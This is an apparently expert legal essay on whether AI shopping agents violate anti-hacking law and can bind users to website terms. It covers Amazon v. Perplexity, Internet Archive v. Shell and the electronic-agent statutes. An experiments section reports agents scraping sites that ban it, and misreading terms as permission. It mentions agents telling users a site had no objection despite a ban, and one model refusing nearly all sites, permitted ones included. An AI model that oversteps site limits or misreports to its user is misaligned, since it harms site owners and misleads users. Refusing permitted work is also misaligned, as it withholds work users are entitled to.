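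The judges did not find Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a perfect match either. In that case, a California trial court considered a browser extension that recorded the data people received while using Facebook normally and sent it to BrandTotal. The court held that collecting data already on a user's computer was not access to Meta's servers. Smith observed that the Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively, since it navigates Amazon's site. His ruling therefore protects more active software than *BrandTotal* did.

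The safest design for developers is now the one Perplexity described. Cooley advises that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. Some agents run a browser on the developer's servers and log in from there with the customer's details. That arrangement is close to Power's, and a developer that kept using it after receiving a letter from the site could expect a court to apply the reasoning in Chesney's order.

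### What the judges left open

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA. Smith wrote that the opinion did not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that it addressed only access under these two statutes, on the evidence so far. The case was at the preliminary injunction stage, so Amazon can still try to prove at trial that Perplexity gains entry to its servers.

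**Authorization.** The judges did not decide whether Chesney was right that a customer's permission cannot replace Amazon's. If a later court finds that an agent's developer does access a site, this question will probably decide the case. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr 2026) proposes answering it with a test for shared passwords that Kerr published in 2016. Under that test, someone who uses another person's account shares the account holder's authorization only while acting as that person's agent. Kerr compares this to a man giving an employee his house key to feed his pets.

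Under Kerr's test, an agent's access is authorized when it buys the coffee its user asked for, but would not be if its developer used the same login to collect prices for its own business. This fits how most people understand lending someone a key. The test is harder to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where the account holders' consent no longer authorized access once Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter.

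Smith declined to consider what counts towards the $5,000 loss threshold. Chesney had counted the cost of building tools to keep Comet out. The statute's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, but Amazon's filings, as the opinion describes them, do not mention the kind of technological harm that *Van Buren* emphasized.

Smith did not rule out liability in tort, and he wrote in a footnote that the outcome does not affect Amazon's ability to control access through "private terms of service for its users." He mentioned only users, and while customers accept the Conditions of Use, Amazon had not yet shown that Perplexity did.

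### Amazon turns to its terms

On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Amazon warned in its petition that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents," according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10, leaving the ruling in place.

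Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation could also matter to the old claims. Smith relied on the account that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, and evidence that it does would give Amazon the different record he had in mind.

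The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup stating that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that whatever users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. If Muse contacts Amazon from Meta's own computers, Meta's position under the CFAA is weaker than Perplexity's.

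Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This explains what Amazon wants, but it is less clear whom Amazon could sue. Its clearest contract is with its customers, to whom the popup is addressed. Suing them would be bad business, and Amazon would struggle to prove that it lost anything when a customer's agent bought from it. It could instead close their accounts, or sue the developer for inducing customers to break the terms, as Meta tried to do with Bright Data before dropping the case.

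A direct contract claim against Perplexity would have to overcome Amazon's defeat on access. Amazon repeatedly told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, so notice should be easy to prove. But under *Register.com*, a company that knows a site's terms accepts them by continuing to use the site, and Perplexity can now cite an appeals court for the view that its customers, not Perplexity, are using Amazon. Amazon would answer that Smith was interpreting "access" in a criminal statute, and that courts may take a broader view of who uses a website in contract cases. Southwest won against BoardFirst, which checked passengers in at their request, but BoardFirst was itself using Southwest's site.

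## Can software agree to terms? Internet Archive v. Shell

Whether Amazon can enforce its terms against Perplexity depends partly on who is agreeing when a program clicks. In *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), a federal judge in Colorado considered a simpler version of this question. A crawler had copied a website with a notice that copying formed a contract, and the crawler's operator said none of its staff had read the notice.

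### A contract by copying

Suzanne Shell ran Profane Justice, a website for people accused of child abuse or neglect. Its copyright notice stated in capitals that anyone who copied or distributed anything on the site was "entering into a contract." The contract charged $5,000 for each page copied, payable in advance, and $50,000 for each failure to prepay, plus costs and triple damages. For each unauthorized use, it also gave Shell a $250,000 claim secured on the copier's land and belongings.

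The Internet Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine, copied the site about 87 times between May 1999 and October 2004. In December 2005 Shell asked the Archive to remove the copies and demanded $100,000. Under her notice, she could have claimed $4.35 million before tripling if each visit counted as one failure to prepay. The Archive removed the copies and sued for a ruling that it had not infringed her copyright. Shell, who represented herself, counterclaimed for copyright infringement, breach of contract, theft, racketeering and conversion (taking control of someone else's property).

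The Archive asked the judge to dismiss every claim except the copyright claim. It argued that a visitor saw the terms only after copying, and that Shell had not alleged that any person at the Archive knew of them. In *Register.com*, by contrast, Verio had admitted knowing the terms.

Chief Judge Lewis Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed Shell's conversion, theft and racketeering claims but let her contract claim continue. She had alleged that every page of her site carried a notice of the contract, and at that stage he had to accept her account over the Archive's. He acknowledged that "the absence of human consent to this contract" might defeat her claim, but thought she should first have a chance to gather evidence.

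He therefore did not decide that a crawler can accept terms. He also applied a lenient standard, under which a judge could dismiss a claim only if no set of facts would support it. Three months later, the Supreme Court abandoned that standard and required complaints to state a plausible claim. Cvent's contract claim against Eventbrite failed that test in 2010, and Shell's might have too.

Assuming that a contract existed, Babcock held that copyright law did not preempt (override) it, because a promise to pay $5,000 a page goes well beyond what copyright gives an owner. The Archive also argued, but only in a footnote, that the terms were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. He declined to decide that question without more facts.

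The two sides settled on April 25, 2007. In a joint announcement, the Internet Archive (2007) recognized Shell's copyright and regretted that including her site had led to a lawsuit, but it did not concede that it had made a contract. Weeks earlier, Ottaviani (2007) had asked in *Can A Spider Enter Into A Binding Contract?* whether the result depended on a "live" individual having viewed the terms, and the settlement left that question unanswered.

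### What the statutes on electronic agents settle

Babcock's order does not mention the statutes on automated contracts. The main one is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, often almost word for word, as in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. The uniform act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step.

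Section 14 provides that two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions." The commissioners gave the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock runs low, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order. Neither company can escape the sale by arguing that no employee saw it. In the commissioners' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

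A website owner in Shell's position could cite section 14 to rebut the argument that a human must have agreed. But the section provides only that a contract "may" form in this way, and the commissioners left the ordinary law of contract formation in place. In their comment, they conclude that a visitor who opens a website without identifying herself or indicating agreement may have no legal relationship with its owner. They think a restriction should bind her if she has to click "agree" to it before she gets the information.

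The carmaker example also shows the limits of inferring intention from programming. The carmaker set up its system to order parts, so it intended to place those orders. The Archive set up its crawler to copy pages, which is good evidence that it meant to copy Shell's site but very weak evidence that it meant to promise her $5,000 a page.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) similarly prohibits denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable to someone.

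The closest thing to an answer is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in 2024 and published with a guide the next year. The model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose," even if the result was unexpected.

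Earlier UN texts were written on the assumption that each party ran its own software. The 2024 model law also covers systems that a third party runs as a service, which describes most AI agents. The factors its guide suggests for identifying the system's user are who deployed it, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. These factors may point to different people. UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing what a party using such a system intends or knows, but left the question to judges.

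### Whose contract is it?

If an AI agent working for a customer clicks a button marked "I agree," the site's operator might claim that the click binds the customer, the company that developed the agent, or both. The customer or the developer might reply that it binds nobody.

**The customer** is the obvious candidate. The commissioners regard an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit took the same view of Perplexity's Assistant when it held that the customer was probably the one accessing Amazon. Agency law, the body of rules on when one person can act for another, leads to much the same conclusion. Someone who sends an assistant to collect a rental car, with instructions to sign what the desk requires, is bound by an ordinary rental agreement even without seeing it.

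Software cannot literally be an agent in American law, because only a person can be one. Judges could still apply agency rules to software by analogy, which could limit the customer's responsibility for what it accepts. For example, an assistant sent to collect a rental car has no authority to buy the car, and the rental company should realize this. If judges instead treat software purely as a tool, there is no question of whether it exceeded its authority, and the customer could be responsible for anything it accepts.

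The model law offers a middle course in article 8, which is optional. Under that article, a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it, and the party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. This rule would have given the Archive a good defence against the Profane Justice terms, because someone running a crawler would not expect it to promise $5,000 a page, and Shell could hardly have believed that the Archive did.

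The case against the developer starts with its control over the agent. The commissioners wrote that a record belongs to the person "operating or programing" the machine. That phrase worked well when one company did both, as the carmaker did. With a shopping agent, the developer trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers, while the customer types one sentence. The developer also decides whether the agent reads terms before accepting them, which most customers could not check.

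But the developer doesn't want or pay for the concert ticket or the coffee. The contract benefits the customer and serves the customer's purpose, and I expect most courts to give those facts more weight than the developer's control over the model. If the developer also uses the visit to collect prices for its own product, it is using the system for its own purpose, and the site can reasonably argue that any promise made during the visit is the developer's.

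Both the customer and the developer of an AI agent could be bound by a site's terms, though usually by separate promises. A human agent who signs for someone else becomes a party to the contract if they conceal that they are acting for anyone. This rule gives the site little help against the developer, because AI agents tend to enter the customer's name and conceal that a program is typing, so the site knows who its customer is. The site would do better to show that the developer accepted the terms through its own conduct, as Kiwi did by buying tickets on Southwest's site.

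In *Shell*, the Archive's position was that neither its software nor any person had agreed to the terms. That remains a strong argument when no one had to accept them. If nobody knew of a clause and the software did nothing that a reasonable site owner could take for agreement, there is no assent to attribute to anyone. A program's click can count as the customer's own act, but if she would not have made a promise by opening a page herself, she does not make one when her program opens it.

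### What an agent reads and what its user knows

Type size and link colour don't matter to a crawler or to an agent that reads a page's code. An agent that works from screenshots, as Perplexity's Assistant does, might miss pale grey text, but for different reasons than a hurried shopper would.

I think a judge would do better to keep asking what a person would have noticed on the page, even when the visitor used an agent. A site's owner designs one page for all visitors and usually cannot tell which of them are using agents. If the test were instead what the software processed, almost every footer link would give notice, and shoppers would lose the protection of *Nguyen* by using an agent. Keeping the visibility test does mean that a customer could escape terms because of a design flaw that had no effect on her agent.

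Courts readily find notice in clickwrap agreements, Atkinson explains, because people who must click "I agree" necessarily learn that terms exist. If a software agent clicks instead, its user may never learn this. A court would probably enforce the terms anyway, but it would have to rely on the user's decision to delegate the clicking rather than on notice.

If the agent opens the terms and the model processes every word, the user's knowledge may depend on how a court classifies the agent. Under the rule Judge Chen applied in *hiQ*, a company knows what its employees have a duty to report to it. A tool is not an employee, so the rule would not apply to it, but if a court treats the agent like a human assistant, the user might be taken to know whatever it read. That would be harsh if the agent never mentioned the terms. If it did mention them and the user told it to continue, she has actual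 notice in the ordinary sense.

Lawyers for retailers are already preparing for this argument. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advise clients to keep detailed copies of each version of their pages so they can distinguish what a page displayed from what an AI tool may have told the customer. They also recommend conspicuous consent mechanisms and terms that expressly prohibit automated agents.

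### How agents handle terms in experiments

For ScrapeBench, Imperial and colleagues asked six AI models to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 sites that prohibited it in their terms or robots.txt. Given only that request, five of the models almost never refrained from scraping, and the sixth, Grok 4.20, refrained on 11% of sites. When the researchers added links to each site's terms and robots.txt, GPT-5.2 opened the terms on 82.8% of the sites but refrained on only 14.2%.

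Reading the terms did not ensure that the model understood them. The researchers sampled 1,260 violations and found that the model gave a reason in 535. In 69.7% of those, it concluded that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as giving permission. When the researchers pasted the full text of the terms and robots.txt into the request, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refrained from scraping on more than 70% of sites.

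For comparison, the researchers gave 180 people a button that would scrape each of 15 sites. Those who received links opened the terms of sites that prohibited scraping 38.9% of the time, less than half as often as GPT-5.2. But people who read the terms refrained from scraping 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who did not read them.

These results make an agent's log poor evidence of what anyone understood. A log may prove that the software downloaded a ban on bots, even though the agent told its user that the site had no objection. The study counts any scraping of a site that prohibits it as a violation, so it measures whether agents obey the bans. Under the consumer cases, many of those sites would not have a contract with the person who gave the instruction.

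Another test instruction told the models to ignore the site's robots.txt and terms. Claude refused on 99.7% of the prohibited sites and on 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the instruction without checking the site. Such an instruction is also useful evidence for the site, because a user who typed it can hardly claim that she had no reason to know there were terms.

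Consenting to tracking through a cookie banner is not the same as agreeing to a contract, but an agent faces a similar choice about whether to click. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on a banner at the foot of a page that they could safely ignore. GPT-4o accepted it in none of ten attempts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted it every time. No model opened the detailed settings on any banner in the study. All of them declined a pop-up that used false urgency to push for acceptance.

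Those models are old now, and ten attempts is a small test, but the user's choice of software evidently decided whether she "consented." A click on a consent screen can have immediate effects. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), an agent's confirmed clicks on consent screens across 71 sites were followed by an average of 8.96 web domains new to the visit, compared with 0.42 after its ordinary clicks. Many of these domains belonged to advertising companies.

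Agents can also comply with conditions they read. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini browser agent refused to complete a survey in all 90 attempts in February 2026 because the consent form required authentic human responses. A developer that builds an agent to follow such conditions will find it harder to argue that checking terms is impractical.

*ScrapeBench* suggests that the law might require developers to give their models standing instructions to comply with sites' terms, since ordinary users are unlikely to paste those terms into a request. *terms.txt* instead proposes that a site publish a numbered version of its terms in a file that software can fetch before its first request. The agent would sign its requests with its operator's key and, when needed, carry a token showing which user had delegated the task. The site could return a receipt for access. These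 records would make it much easier to prove who sent the agent and which terms were on offer, but a court would still have to decide whether fetching the file and then using the site amounted to agreement.

### Buying one ticket

Maya tells the agent in her web browser to buy one ticket for Saturday's concert for under $80. The ticket site's footer links to terms that ban bots and make all sales final. She needs an account to buy, and the sign-up page has a clear notice beside the button: "By clicking Create account, you agree to our Terms of Use." The agent runs on her computer, fills in her name and email address, and pays $72 with her saved card.

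| Step | Whom the terms or the sale probably bind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the event page | Nobody | A footer link alone did not bind the buyer in *Nguyen* |
| It opens the terms but does not mention them to Maya | Still nobody | She doesn't know of them and has not agreed |
| It clicks "Create account" | Maya, to the terms | The notice explains the click, and she used the software to buy |
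| It pays for the ticket | Maya and the site, to the sale | Section 14 lets the two systems make the contract |

Maya would contest the third step, because she asked for a ticket and said nothing about opening an account. The best answer is that the site sells only to account holders, so permission to buy there reasonably includes permission to sign up. That answer would be much weaker if the sign-up terms had also enrolled her in a $30 monthly membership. She could then argue that her instructions gave the assistant no authority to accept the membership, and that the site should have known she did not expect it. If the notice had been as hard to see as ClassPass's, she could also make the usual consumer arguments, although the site would reply that her agent had read the notice without difficulty.

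The terms Maya accepted through her software ban that software. She could argue that a click that breaks a contract cannot also be agreement to it, but Kiwi made this argument against Southwest and lost. So Maya is probably in breach as soon as she has a contract, but the site, like Amazon, would have little to gain by suing her. The site cannot deny the sale solely because no employee reviewed it, since its server is also an electronic agent, but its terms might let it cancel tickets that bots bought.

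Suppose the agent buys a ticket for Sunday by mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo certain errors they make when dealing with a company's automated system. It covers Maya's own slips, but the commissioners' comment leaves errors by software to the general law of mistake. That law is unlikely to help her, because the site would have no reason to suspect that an order for a Sunday ticket was a mistake. She would have to seek her $72 from the agent's developer, if the developer's terms allow that.

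The developer has not clicked anything on its own behalf, so on these facts it is probably not a party to the site's terms. If the site sent the developer a letter quoting the ban, the developer could answer, as Perplexity now can, that the customer is the one using the site. A 2016 federal statute on ticket bots applies with or without a contract, but it targets people who get around a ticket site's technical controls on purchases. Buying one ticket through an ordinary account would not normally do that.

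The result could change if the agent ran in a browser on the developer's servers and logged in from there. The developer would then be in much the same position as BoardFirst. If the developer kept going after the letter, the terms might well bind both Maya, through the sign-up page, and the developer, through its own continued use.
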